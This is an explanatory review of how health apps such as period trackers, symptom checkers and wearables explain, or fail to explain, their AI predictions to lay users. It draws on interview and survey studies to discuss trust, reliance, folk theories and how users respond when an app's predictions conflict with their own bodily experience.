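# Explaining AI predictions to the users of health apps: trust, missing explanations and unannounced changes

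## What do health apps predict, and how much do they explain?

Health apps are programs, mostly on phones and watches, that people use to track their own health. Some only keep records, but many also make predictions. These apps use data that the user enters or a sensor records to infer something nobody measured, such as the date of the next period, the illness behind a headache or how far the body has recovered overnight. Most people who read these predictions are lay users, meaning they use the app for themselves and have no professional training in medicine or machine learning (fitting a computer model to past data instead of writing out its rules by hand).

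Lay users usually see the result and little else. Researchers who study explanation ask what information should accompany it. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, a study of menstrual apps, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as any information for end users about how the predictive features work or why they produced a certain prediction. Many apps offer little that meets even this broad definition.

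What needs explaining also changes over time. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, a 2025 test of consumer wearables, points out that makers of fitness watches and rings revise their algorithms from time to time, and that a revision can alter how a device calculates even resting heart rate. A change to the model, the scale or the screen is unannounced if no notice of it appears where users would see it.

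### What the apps infer, and from what

Period trackers have the simplest design. The University of Otago's *What are menstrual apps and how do they work?* divides them into the data that users enter, an algorithm, and the output on the screen. Users enter their typical cycle length at sign-up and then log the dates of their periods. Nearly every general-purpose tracker shows a predicted date for the next period, and most add a day of ovulation and a "fertile window" around it. The algorithm appears to combine the user's own past cycles with estimates for the general population, but outsiders can't confirm this because the companies treat the details as commercially sensitive.

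Users of period trackers can log far more than dates, but the apps may not use all of it in their predictions. In *Reimagining the cycle*, Tylstedt and colleagues (2023) examined nine popular trackers and found options for logging moods, sex, water intake, shivering and salt cravings. In the University of Sydney's *Can you trust your period-tracking app?* (2024), Tessa Copp and Emmalee Ford distinguish calendar-based apps, which use cycle length alone, from apps that also use body temperature, cervical mucus or hormone levels in urine. These bodily signs relate directly to ovulation and can make the estimate more accurate. But many apps record them without using them in the prediction, so a woman may take her temperature every morning without it affecting the prediction she gets.

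Many calendar-based apps place ovulation 14 days before the next expected period. In the large datasets that Copp and Ford cite, only 13% of women ovulate on day 14, and in one study cycle length varied by five days or more for over half of the women. These apps guess the ovulation date from a period date that is itself a guess. Some trackers also predict moods and premenstrual symptoms, and only the user can say whether those predictions came true.

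Symptom checkers take in complaints and return possible diagnoses, advice on care, or both. The advice, which *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026) calls self-triage, covers whether to seek care, how urgently, and at what kind of institution. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (2024) tested eight checkers on heart attack cases. One asked an average of nearly 43 questions per case and returned up to five diagnoses. According to Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2021), developers have built symptom checkers with hand-written rules, deep learning, and Bayesian methods, which start from how common each illness is and adjust the odds as symptoms are entered. The evidence so far suggests that accuracy is limited, but Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Symptom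 checkers* (2026), think this evidence has a high risk of bias.

Sleep and recovery scores come from devices on the wrist or finger. A sleep laboratory identifies sleep stages from brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity, none of which a watch measures. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (2026) describes how a watch uses an accelerometer to register movement and an optical sensor to measure the pulse. A machine-learning model then estimates sleep stages from stillness, heart rate and heart rate variability (the small differences in time between heartbeats). Readiness or recovery scores add a further inference to these estimates. *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables* (2026) lists their usual inputs as resting heart rate, heart rate variability and sleep, with variability affecting the score most because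 it changes most from day to day.

Health chatbots are the most loosely defined category. *Existing Barriers Faced by and Future Design Recommendations for Direct-to-Consumer Health Care* (He, Zheng and Ding, 2023), a review of research on consumer apps, classes them under information inquiry, in which the app draws on a large stock of health information to compose an answer to the user's question. The answer may simply define a medical term, or it may be a guess at what is wrong, which requires an inference about the user's body. A chat format is little indication of the kind of system behind it, since all ten symptom checkers that Woodcock and colleagues surveyed were chatbots, and the period tracker Flo also presents some of its predictions in a chat.

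### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Trust is the user's belief that the app's output is dependable. Researchers have to measure it from what users report, mostly in questionnaires. Reliance is acting on the output, such as by packing period products, skipping a run, seeing a doctor or staying at home. Researchers can observe these actions directly.

People often act on predictions they trust, but other things also affect what they do. Someone may believe a low recovery score and run anyway because friends are waiting, or doubt a symptom checker and follow it because no doctor has a free appointment. Some cases in the interviews by Zhou and colleagues are less clear-cut. One woman with irregular periods had found no single tracker she could rely on, so she consulted several and averaged their dates. Another had used her app for years but, when asked, did not know how much she trusted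 it. A third liked notifications about what she "should" do that day but then did what she wanted.

Questionnaires are designed to measure both faith in a system and willingness to act on its output, which Woodcock and colleagues asked about separately. Answers about willingness to act are still only intentions, and these are hard to measure reliably when respondents don't have the illness in question.

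Calibrated trust is high where the app tends to be right and low where it tends to be wrong, so more trust is not automatically better. He et al. contrast it with overtrust, which exceeds what the system can do, and with distrust, in which people are less willing to trust the AI than a comparable human provider even though the AI performs better.

According to *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, smartwatches commonly label as sleep 95% or more of the time that a laboratory scores as sleep. For individual sleep stages, the figure ranges from roughly 50% to 86%, depending on the stage and the device. Watches also tend to mistake lying awake for light sleep. A user with calibrated trust would therefore rely more on the watch's finding that she was asleep at three in the morning than on its count of minutes in deep sleep, but she has no way of knowing that she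 should if both appear in the same typeface on the same screen.

Over-reliance means following the app when it is wrong. Unlike overtrust, it concerns a single act. Suppose a symptom checker is right nine times in ten and a user believes exactly that. Her trust is calibrated, but if she follows its results, she will still over-rely on it in the one case in ten where it is wrong, unless something about that case reveals the error. The harm depends on the type of error. In the studies that He and colleagues reviewed, false alarms led to stress and unnecessary treatment, while false reassurance delayed diagnosis.

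### One period date, shown five ways

An invented example shows what an explanation might add. A woman has logged cycles of 27, 30, 28, 33 and 27 days, an average of 29. Her latest period began on 1 March, so an app that simply adds the average to that date predicts the next one for 30 March. The app could show her this prediction in several ways.

| Form | Wording on the screen |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Next period: 30 March. |
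| How-explanation | Next period: 30 March. Your last five cycles lasted 27, 30, 28, 33 and 27 days, an average of 29. |
| Counterfactual explanation | Next period: 30 March. Had your 33-day cycle lasted 28 days, the date would be 29 March. |
| Social proof | Next period: 30 March. For 8,000 people with cycles like yours, the next period came after 29 days. |
| Range | Next period: between 28 March and 3 April. |

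A how-explanation names the inputs or past cases that led to the output. Woodcock and colleagues describe two technical versions. Input influence lists each input with the size of its contribution, and case-based reasoning shows the past case most like the present one. For the period date, the list of cycles lets the user redo the calculation and catch a mistake. If she had forgotten to log one period, the app would treat the 27-day and 30-day cycles as a single cycle of 57 days. It would then average 57, 28, 33 and 27, get a little over 36, and predict 6 April. That date alone would look like a slightly late period, but she could spot the error from the 57-day cycle in the list.

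A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. If the 33-day cycle had lasted 28 days, the five cycles would have summed to 140 days, giving an average of 28 and a predicted date of 29 March. The case for this form starts from ordinary conversation, where someone who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind, which philosophers call the foil. A traveller leaving on the 29th may want to know why her period isn't predicted for that day, and the counterfactual explains this in one line. It also lets her see how little a single cycle matters, since changing one by five days moves the date by one day. However, it doesn't show her the other four cycles. Other counterfactuals are also true, such as cutting the 30-day cycle to 25, which would have given 29 March as well, so somebody has to choose which to display.

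Social proof supports an output by citing the number of similar people who had the same result. Woodcock and colleagues treat it as case-based reasoning reduced to a count. The count alone doesn't show how likely the result is, because the 8,000 people in the table could be most of those with similar cycles or a small minority. When Woodcock's team wrote mock explanations for their own experiment on trust, they used a count of 8,217 because people in pilot interviews had taken lower numbers as a sign of less advanced AI.

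Unlike the other forms, the range gives no reason for the prediction. It shows how far off the prediction could be, which counts as explanation in the broad sense because it is information about how well the app works. The limits come from her shortest and longest logged cycles, 27 and 33 days after 1 March, but her next period isn't guaranteed to fall between them. If her cycles vary at random around a steady pattern, the next one is equally likely to take any of the six places when ranked by length with the logged cycles. It would fall outside the range in first or last place, so it has a four in six chance of falling within it. Ties, which are common because cycles are counted in whole days, improve that chance slightly. To be accurate, the caption would have to add that about one period in three may arrive outside the dates shown. Improving those odds would require a wider range.

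All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output, not just a plausible reason for it. Faithfulness is easy to achieve when the model is an average, but the wording can still be ambiguous. An app that used the median, the middle value of the five, would predict 29 March, and the caption "calculated from your last five cycles" would describe it just as well. If a tracker mixes in population estimates, a caption that mentions only the user's own cycles is false by omission. Faithfulness is harder to achieve with a chatbot because a language model generates its stated reasons as text, just as it generates the answer, so a fluent reason is weak evidence of how the answer was produced.

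### What apps disclose in practice

The most direct evidence on symptom checkers is a survey of ten commercial products that Woodcock and colleagues published in November 2021. The explanations were typically one sentence long and came in two forms. Some named the one or two symptoms that most supported the suggested illness. Others offered social proof, stating how many people with the same symptoms had turned out to have that illness. Woodcock's team class both as how-explanations. Users could not choose a different kind, and the team observed no counterfactual explanations.

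A full input-influence explanation shows positive and negative contributions, whereas the one-sentence version keeps only the strongest points in favour. A user with a headache learns that nausea supported migraine but not which of her answers counted against it, although she would want to check those first if she suspected a mistake. Woodcock's team attributed the brevity to software designers' belief that complexity puts people off. The sample is small and ageing, since the survey covered ten products in 2021, before general-purpose chatbots became widespread.

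Disclaimers, however, are common. All eight checkers in the 2024 heart attack study returned lists of diagnoses, yet their terms of use described them as "not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice, or treatment". *Exploring Laypersons’ Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App* (2025), an interview study, connects this legal position with the lack of transparency. Officially, the app only presents information and users have to interpret it themselves, which the study calls a design flaw.

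In *Analyzing Description, User Understanding and Expectations of AI in Mobile Health Applications*, published before spring 2023, Su and colleagues collected 40 popular health apps that claimed to use AI and compared their app store descriptions with users' reviews. Prediction was one of four common AI features, alongside recommendation, recognition and conversation. When a description didn't explain the AI adequately, users tried to work out for themselves what it was and how well it performed. Such informal accounts of how an algorithm works are usually called folk theories. App store descriptions are advertising, so an app with a vague one might still explain its AI properly once installed, and people who write reviews are not a representative sample of users.

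Tylstedt and colleagues chose the top nine results of a search for menstrual trackers in the Google app store on 14 October 2022, paid for the full versions, and entered the same fictional user into each: 25 years old, healthy, no hormonal contraception. They then kept diaries through two invented cycles. Entering data was easy and well guided, but the researchers found no explanation of how the apps processed the entries or arrived at a period date, and a logged symptom typically became just a tiny icon in the calendar. One researcher noted that the tracker Clue repeatedly displayed messages saying it was getting smarter and had updated its predictions, without showing what had changed.

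Most of the nine apps put ovulation on exactly day 14 or 15, with no margin of error. Tylstedt and colleagues cite a study of 696 menstrual cycles in which only 10% of women with 28-day cycles ovulated on day 14, and the day ranged from 10 to 22. For a cycle that began on 1 March, ovulation could therefore fall anywhere from 10 to 22 March, but the screen shows a single date. Two cycles of fictional data cannot show how an app behaves after years of real use. But the fictional user was the easy case, a young woman with regular cycles, the kind of user these apps are designed for, and she still got a precise date without a warning.

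Newer reviews describe a similar situation. *Motivations for Use, User Experience and Quality of Reproductive Health Mobile Applications*, from 2025, reports that many apps disclose neither their limits nor how they calculate predictions. It cites an earlier review in which only 9% of apps predicted the fertile window accurately, and other studies in which the share of adequate apps was closer to a fifth. *Mobile Apps for Women’s Physiology Tracking*, from 2026, reports accuracies approaching 85% to 90% for apps that combine several bodily signals, under optimal adherence. These higher figures measure the accuracy of predictions from the best-equipped apps, not the share of apps that are accurate, so they are compatible with the earlier ones. A lay user may well apply them to a tracker that uses only her period dates. The 2026 review warns of an "illusion of precision" and recommends showing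 confidence ranges, which roughly corresponds to the last row of the table above.

Recovery scores are no more transparent. *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* (2026) describes the algorithms and weightings behind commercial readiness scores as largely undisclosed. The 2025 wearables test reports that some manufacturers offer some insight into the design of their algorithms, but little into what changes the readiness or recovery score, which is the number most users look at. A user can know that heart rate variability goes into her score but not whether last night's short sleep lowered it by two points or twenty. Researchers do not always disclose more. *Mobile Health (mHealth) Apps in Sport Training* (2026) reports that, of 23 studies that described their sport-training app as AI, machine learning or deep learning, most disclosed no algorithm, and that other studies used automated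 processing without describing it.

In the broadest count, He and colleagues searched the literature up to 27 March 2023 and found 32 studies of consumer health AI apps. Ten reported that the explanations in existing apps were insufficient. Four studies reported a lack of explanations of medical matters, such as specialist terms, and two reported a lack of explanations of how the AI worked. These are counts of studies, so they don't give the proportion of apps that explain too little. Many of the other 22 studies set out to build or test a system and had no reason to raise the matter, so they can't be counted as finding the explanations sufficient. The ten also include the study of 40 app descriptions, so the two findings are not independent.

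Three of the 32 studies reported that the explanations users received were unhelpful. Too much detail overloaded users, who might then ignore the advice as well. In one study, users dismissed poor explanations as "invalid, meaningless, not legit, or a bunch of crap" and looked for confirmation elsewhere. The review also reports a commercial concern about counterfactual explanations. If users can freely edit the inputs to see how the result changes, one paying customer could enter a whole family's data. This concern and the secrecy around period-tracking algorithms suggest that companies withhold some explanations for business reasons, and would continue to do so even if the technology improved.

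Users' impressions of how well an app explains itself are a separate measure. In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 137 people in Bangladesh each tried one of three symptom checkers, Ada, WebMD or Symptomate, and rated its explainability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. The four developers in the same project acknowledged that current health apps explain very little. The respondents were educated and read English well, which may have raised the ratings. Users may also rate an explanation fairly well regardless of its content.

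Some period trackers offer some explanation. Flo, for example, has a screen that describes how it uses data to generate predictions, which Zhou and colleagues reproduce. But menstrual apps generally avoid AI terms in their interfaces and marketing, and most of the 14 women interviewed had to guess which features used AI. They mostly guessed right, but several had studied AI and one was a doctor, so the sample was not representative of lay users. Even so, one woman had not known that her apps used any AI. She thought there might be a quick guide somewhere but had not looked for it. Another said that nobody reads thirty pages of terms and conditions.

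## How do users come to trust a prediction that nobody has explained?

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 women, 13 of whom were still using a menstrual app although they could not say in any detail how it made its predictions. One said the predictions were correct so often that "I just trust that the technology works". She added that the app worked for her even if it was making everything up.

Zhou's team recruited women aged 18 to 35 through the first author's personal contacts and adverts in closed Facebook groups, excluding anyone who had never used an app's AI features. The participants lived in Sweden, Denmark, Iceland or Germany. In interviews that lasted 24 minutes on average, they described their tracking habits. The researchers also showed them three screenshots from Flo, with predictions of periods, symptoms and fertility, and asked what they thought of the explanations.

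Much of what the women guessed matched how such systems generally work. The researchers could not check the guesses against the apps' own models, because the companies keep those secret. Six of the women knew of limits that the apps had not mentioned, such as the assumption that cycles are regular. Five realised that accuracy depends on what the user logs, and seven realised that the predictions also draw on other people's data. Their knowledge came from sign-up screens, from studying AI and, in one case, from working as an analyst on self-tracking apps.

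The women struggled to answer when the researchers asked how their entries led to a prediction. One supposed there was "some kind of average somewhere" that the app adjusted as she entered data, but said she was just guessing. Another assumed that the system used other people's data but could not tell whether this affected her results. A third said she would be lying if she claimed to understand it. They knew something about this type of software in general but very little about the app they used. For example, a woman can know that irregular cycles make predictions worse and not know whether her app accounts for hers.

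Four of the women were ambivalent about how the features worked or uninterested in it. One said that the apps had not explicitly told her and that she had not bothered to find out. Others blamed the length of the terms and conditions or had never looked for a guide. Only the woman who found her app very reliable gave trust as her reason.

### A record of being right

Users can easily check a predicted period date against the day their period starts. For *Flowing data*, Mohan and Jenkins (2025) interviewed 25 current and former users of period trackers from several countries. The interviewees split almost equally on whether the predictions were accurate. Five had switched apps or stopped using them because of poor predictions.

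However, an app's good record may depend more on the user's body than on the app. In *Period tracker applications*, researchers entered set cycle histories for model users into a range of apps and examined what each predicted for the sixth cycle. Every app was right for one of the model users, but for the one with irregular cycles, the apps predicted the period two to eight days too late. Similarly, in the interviews in *A mixed methods exploratory study of women's relationships*, women with regular cycles were generally satisfied with the accuracy of their apps, while women with irregular cycles were frustrated. If a woman's cycle always lasts 28 days, an app that simply adds 28 days to the start date of her last period will always be right. Her trust in the app is calibrated as long as her cycles stay regular, but she has little evidence of how well it would predict her periods if they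 changed.

An app's record on period dates also doesn't show whether its ovulation dates are accurate. For the University of Otago's *Menstrual App Users* study, which ran from 2019 to 2021, researchers interviewed 25 people in New Zealand, aged from their early twenties to their late thirties, who were not trying to conceive. According to the highlights in the university's *Results*, the interviewees appreciated ovulation predictions but were unsure how the apps made them and had concerns about their accuracy. Some still relied on the predictions to avoid pregnancy. Those who used no other method did not think of this as contraception, and interviewees found the risk more acceptable when they did not strongly intend to prevent a pregnancy.

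In NZ Doctor's *Potential and pitfalls of menstrual apps to be investigated*, the researcher Bryndl Hohmann-Marriott says that predictions of the next period can be useful to people with regular cycles, but that tests have found the ovulation dates too imprecise for either conceiving or preventing pregnancy. Ovulation is hard to detect, so an app could get it wrong every month without most users noticing. Users who see that an app predicts their periods accurately may also trust its ovulation dates, although the New Zealand team did not test that.

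Some users compare apps with one another. Seven of the women in Zhou's study had tried several trackers or were using more than one at the time. Comparison helps if the apps make different mistakes. But if three trackers all place ovulation 14 days before the next period, their agreement only shows that they share a formula. Chatbot users have a better option, because they can check answers against a separate source. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), five of 15 participants did this with familiar sites such as Mayo Clinic or WebMD. However, a Mayo Clinic page can only confirm that certain symptoms fit an illness, not that the reader has it.

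### Output that seems reasonable

*Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (Ryan, Hogg and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from August and September 2022 with 21 people who had used apps such as Apple Health, Headspace and Flo. The researchers recruited through the website of Stanford's psychiatry department, and the participants who gave their age were between 20 and 36. The interviewers also showed participants two videos of AI health tools for the workplace, since some might never have come across AI in a health app.

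Several participants cared more about whether a recommendation was reasonable than about how the app had reached it. "If the conclusion isn't outrageous and I think it's useful, I'll do it," one said. Another was not interested in which factors weighed a little more than others. It is hard to tell how common this view was, because the 20 of 21 interviews in which explainability came up include everyone who discussed it, whatever they thought.

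Some users defended the app by comparing it with people, who often can't say where an idea or a feeling comes from either. The comparison has some merit, because patients do act on a doctor's hunch. But a patient can question the doctor, who has usually examined her. *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care* reports that emergency patients gave a similar reason for trusting doctors more than the symptom assessment app. One said that a doctor could see and perhaps hear how the patient was doing.

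A few of these patients also thought it nearly impossible for non-experts to judge whether a suggested diagnosis applied to them. If they are right, checking whether a result seems reasonable is a weak test in the cases where it matters most. Users can reject an absurd result this way, but a wrong diagnosis of indigestion would sound sensible to someone with a stomach ache.

People who wear a tracker can compare its output with how they feel. For *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used such devices for at least four months. One participant believed a poor sleep result when it came on a day of feeling very tired. Another had found the readings accurate when running but sometimes strange when sitting still. With rules like these, users calibrate their own trust to the situation instead of trusting the device in general. The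 rules depend on bodily sensations being reliable, and Meng and colleagues point out that a delayed or misleading sensation can reinforce an error when it agrees with the device.

### Doctors, regulators and brands

Users who can't judge the output may rely on someone who seems able to. Ryan's participants said they would trust an app more if a physician recommended it or a health organisation backed it. One was using a tracking method approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and wanted AI health recommendations to face the same scrutiny as drugs. Regulatory approval is better evidence than popularity because somebody has examined the product. But it covers only the function the regulator reviewed, and users could easily assume it covers everything else on the screen.

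Shokralla, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,228 people in the winter of 2022–23 for *Trust and Use of Recommendations for Health Apps Among European Residents*. Four fifths of the respondents had degrees. Most trusted advice on apps from health professionals (80.4%) and from government or health authorities (59.9%), but only 9.2% trusted app manufacturers. Yet just 33.6% had used a professional's advice to choose an app, slightly fewer than had asked family and friends.

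In *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, a survey of 634 people, the odds of using a symptom checker were about twice as high among those whose family and friends encouraged it. The odds were about a third higher with encouragement from a family doctor, but the margin of error included no effect at all. In the same survey, 79.2% trusted the tools' advice on where to seek care and 63% thought their diagnoses accurate, so trust in these tools is widespread even without a doctor's encouragement.

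Users can take a maker's reputation as a sign that it will protect their data or that its product is accurate. When Ryan's participants said they felt safe with a company like Google or Amazon, they mostly meant that they trusted it to protect their data, though others distrusted large companies for profiting from that data. The older adults in Meng's study treated reputation as a sign of accuracy. One didn't know how the big brands' devices worked but felt the companies "wouldn't cut corners". Another, choosing between two devices with similar interfaces, bought the one that cost roughly four times as much because they thought the other was too cheap to measure properly.

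After buying a device, users treated its display as evidence of whether they could trust it. One of Meng's participants had owned a device that displayed only a heart rate and suspected that the data "might be made up". The replacement showed curves and graphs, and although the participant could not really explain them, they seemed a sign that the device was analysing a lot. Another participant liked a step count that changed immediately. Liang and Ploderer had 22 people track their sleep for three nights with three devices, one of them a medical monitor, and found that participants judged the devices' credibility partly by their functions, interface design and physical appearance. None of these features shows how good the underlying model is. Meng and colleagues call this an "observability gap", in which users can see how polished a product is but not its error rate or the data it failed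 to record.

### The belief in careful logging

Several women in Zhou's study thought their own diligence improved the predictions. One said the app becomes more accurate the more you log. This is partly true, since one forgotten period can throw off the next predicted date.

Users are mistaken if they believe that everything they record in the app improves its prediction. Many of Mohan and Jenkins's interviewees complained that logging additional factors made no difference to the predicted date, as one would expect if the app calculates it from past period dates alone. Even perfect records cannot remove the natural variation between cycles.

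Marketing encourages users to blame themselves when a prediction is wrong. In a talk reported by WHRI, a women's health research institute, Hohmann-Marriott said that many platforms present themselves as "flawless", which implies that any inaccuracy must be the user's fault. A user who accepts this credits the app when the predicted date is right and blames her own logging when it is wrong, so her trust no longer depends on how well the app performs.

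### Folk theories, right and wrong

All these beliefs are part of users' folk theories of how their apps work, and people act on such theories. According to *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), Facebook users made concrete plans based on theirs. Users of a health app may rely on theirs to decide when to have unprotected sex.

One of Zhou's interviewees had a folk theory that was vague but correct, and it helped her judge when to doubt the app. She said her cycles were irregular, so she knew the predicted date might be wrong and treated it as an indication. The tests with set cycle histories support her theory.

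The clearest case of users holding a confident but entirely wrong theory comes from a study of a fake mood meter. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about emotional events from the past three days while a gauge on the page appeared to assess how positive their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift up or down. Participants gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

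Many participants had also tested the system. One noticed that the gauge rose at "father" and concluded that it was "obviously thinking family = nice". It rose again at "trust", which seemed to fit. If upward and downward moves are equally likely, two test words will both go the expected way one time in four, so a short experiment will convince quite a few people of a rule that doesn't exist. Participants also explained away the misses. "I did not give it enough to work with," wrote one, which reflects the same belief in careful logging, although the gauge was driven by a random number generator. This was a small web pilot with volunteers from Reddit and acquaintances of the researchers, so the median is weak evidence about health app users in general. The pilot does show that people can be satisfied with their tests of a system without learning anything true about it.

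Users of real trackers can make similar mistakes. In *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021), some users of automatic stress trackers assumed that the stress value followed their heart rate. One noticed that his stress value stayed normal during exercise even though his heart rate was high. These trackers sensed stress only when the wearer was still, so his observation couldn't show whether heart rate affected the value, although it looks like good evidence that it didn't. To design a better test, he would have needed to know when the tracker sensed stress.

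### Does this mean that users do not need explanations?

Ryan and colleagues conclude that technical explanations may not be crucial to users' trust, as long as the company deals with their worries about personal data. In the other interviews, too, people came to trust apps without an explanation. But users had a fair amount of trust in the mood meter, which had no accuracy at all, so trust is a poor measure of whether users have the information they need. A user who already trusts an app may still need an explanation to learn when not to trust it.

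Users are probably also more curious than they sound. Almost all the participants in *Data Engagement Reconsidered* wanted to learn more about how their devices sensed stress. Those participants couldn't make sense of their numbers, whereas the woman who trusted her period tracker had repeatedly seen its predictions turn out right. Curiosity may depend on whether something has gone wrong, and it may also depend on the stakes, since a period that comes two days early is usually a nuisance and a misjudged fertile window can mean a pregnancy.

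Bad explanations could produce the same indifference. Most of Mohan and Jenkins's interviewees had not read their app's terms or privacy policy thoroughly, but all 25 said they would if it was simple. They might not do so in practice, and they were talking about privacy, not predictions. Still, someone who ignores thirty pages of legal text might read one clear sentence under a predicted date. Some people may also not know what they could ask for. Of the 137 people who answered the survey in *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, about 94% were familiar with AI concepts but only 39.4% recognised the term "explainable AI".

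The samples lean towards satisfied users. Zhou's participants were volunteers who may have been unusually positive about menstrual apps and unusually knowledgeable about AI. Ryan's interviews predate the release of ChatGPT, which changed how the public thinks about AI. Interviews with current users also leave out most of those who lost trust. *Motivations for Use, User Experience and Quality of Reproductive Health Mobile Applications* reports that some users abandon their apps because they doubt the predictions, while others go on trusting them. Meng's sample helps offset this bias, because its participants were decades older and 16 of the 31 had at most a primary education. They too had come to trust their device without understanding it, but they relied on its price and busy graphs, which suggests they may have lacked some of the information they needed.

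Even the participants in Ryan's study who didn't care about explanations wanted to know about the data. One accepted an algorithm that nobody could understand, provided it was trained on data from a large and diverse group of people. Several said they didn't mind how the app decided but wanted to know which of their personal data it considered. Ryan and colleagues describe this as a preference for "what" over "how". But a list of the data behind a prediction is already a basic explanation of how the app made it. A period tracker, for example, could list the past cycles it used under the predicted date.

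## What happens when the app and the body disagree?

Suppose a period tracker predicts high spirits around ovulation, but the user feels sluggish and sad. She can decide that the app is wrong or wonder what is wrong with her. When her period starts, she can tell whether the app predicted the date correctly, but no comparable event shows whether it was right about her mood.

### Doubting the app or oneself

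When a predicted mood or symptom didn't match how they felt, most of the women Zhou and colleagues interviewed questioned themselves, and only two doubted the prediction. One woman described opening her app feeling "sluggish and tired and weird" and reading that she was about to ovulate, a time when she expected to be happy. She wondered whether she was in a depressive phase. She could usually find an ordinary cause, such as the weather or a third hangover in a row, but she missed having the app confirm how she felt.

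Four of the women valued the predictions largely for this kind of confirmation, mostly when they felt bad. One checked where she was in her cycle whenever she felt "crappy", and knowing that her period was approaching made her self-hatred seem less strange. This comforts them, but the habit also makes a mismatch more painful, because a woman who finds no reason in the app still has the bad mood and has to explain it some other way.

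The woman who was puzzled by her low mood at ovulation also changed the dates of past periods until the app's predictions matched her mood better. She reasoned that some of the bleeding might have been spotting (light bleeding outside a period). Zhou's team links this to the lack of a proper way to report wrong predictions in the app.

Edits like hers can also change the app's other predictions. The invented user from earlier had five cycles averaging 29 days, and her next period was due on 30 March. If she moved the start of her latest period from 1 March to 4 March, her last cycle would grow from 27 to 30 days, the average would rise to 29.6, and the predicted date would move to 3 April. The mood predictions might suit her better, but if the original date was right, the new one would be four days late.

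Two of the 14 women doubted themselves, but the general rate of self-doubt can't be estimated from this because not every woman described a mismatch. Some of the others readily accepted that a period date could be wrong, so self-doubt may be stronger for moods than for period dates.

But some women also blame themselves when an app predicts the wrong dates. *Periods, technology and identity* (O'Brien and Garcia Iriarte, 2025) is based on interviews with ten women in Ireland aged 21 to 45, recruited through personal contacts and referrals. One had cycles of up to 40 days and had recently learned that she had polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal disorder that can make periods irregular. She said of the wrong predictions, "it's not the apps' fault. It's just me." Another said the app was never right for her because her periods were so irregular, and doubted that any artificial intelligence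 could do better.

Both women were right that irregular cycles are harder to predict, but that doesn't mean their bodies were at fault, since an app can show a range of dates instead of a single day. Participants described 28 days as the normal cycle length, although almost none of them had a 28-day cycle. One woman, however, said of the apps, "I know my body more than they do."

Self-doubt is sometimes justified. Another of the ten women learned from her app that her periods did not come at the usual intervals and concluded that something was wrong, which she counted as a benefit of tracking. A mismatch can come from a crude formula or a change in the user's health, and the user can't tell which from a predicted date.

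### When a period comes early or late

Broad, Biswakarma and Harper (2022), in *A survey of women's experiences of using period tracker applications*, asked 330 people, nearly all in the UK, about the accuracy of their app's predictions. About 63% said their app got the start date right most of the time, and under 7% said it always did. About 55% said their period had come earlier than predicted, and another 20% said this sometimes happened. About 72% said it had come later than predicted, and another 17% said this sometimes happened.

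Many respondents were unconcerned. One wrote that "my body doesn't run according to an app", and a 49-year-old who never believed the predictions was amused. Others blamed themselves, including a 38-year-old who wrote, "I don't especially blame the app, it's more directed at my own body." Broad and colleagues found this self-blame among people who had not expected the app to be fully accurate. Modest trust in an app therefore doesn't protect users from self-blame, because they can think the app predicts a difficult body as well as it can and still resent their body.

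Late periods caused more distress than early ones. An early period mostly meant being caught without tampons or having a holiday spoiled, though it worried some women who were trying to conceive. A late one raised fears of pregnancy, even in a woman who knew that being late was normal for her, and it could leave the user uncertain for days. Two respondents thought their worry delayed their period further, which would mean that the app's prediction contributed to its own error.

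An 18-year-old whose period was late trusted her contraception more than her app, and became less willing to trust the app. Unlike the women who blamed themselves, she had an independent reason to doubt the app. Other women contacted their doctors, and one respondent's records helped her get a PCOS diagnosis.

The survey can't show how common each reaction was, because the researchers grouped the written answers by theme without counting them and recruited through social media. Most respondents were content overall. Asked to pick up to three feelings about using a tracker, 53% chose "prepared" and 49% "in control", while only 5% chose "frustrated". But according to *Motivations for Use, User Experience and Quality of Reproductive Health Mobile Applications*, repeated wrong predictions can lower users' expectations so that they enter less data, which would tend to make later predictions worse.

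### Cycles that do not fit the app

When cycles vary a lot, a calendar-based app can be wrong by more than two weeks. Suppose a woman's last five cycles lasted 24, 41, 30, 52 and 33 days. An app that had predicted the average of 36 days each time would have been wrong by 3 to 16 days. In perimenopause, the years leading up to the last period, cycles change, and past cycles predict future ones poorly. After menopause there is no natural period to predict, and some hormone treatments cause bleeding on a schedule set by the prescription.

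*Not Just Bleeders* (Tallgren, Havinen and Rousi, 2025) reports on 132 survey responses collected in Finland in February 2024 from people who were dissatisfied with menstrual trackers. Of 78 mentions of a cause, 32 concerned apps that did not allow for varying cycle length. Some apps had refused to accept the length of a cycle that really happened, so users could not record the mismatch. Others had advised users to see a doctor when they already knew why their cycles varied. Respondents wanted to be able to tell the app about hormonal contraception or perimenopause. Because the survey was open only to dissatisfied users, it doesn't show how common these problems are among all users.

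Zhou and her three co-authors experienced several such problems themselves in an eight-week diary study. The first had regular cycles and had used Flo for seven years. The second had PCOS and used Clue and Stardust. The third was past menopause, took hormone therapy and used Balance, an app for menopause. The fourth was in perimenopause and used Clue. They wrote about their feelings, activities and experiences, and took screenshots of the apps. They did not discuss their experiences with each other until they had finished the diaries.

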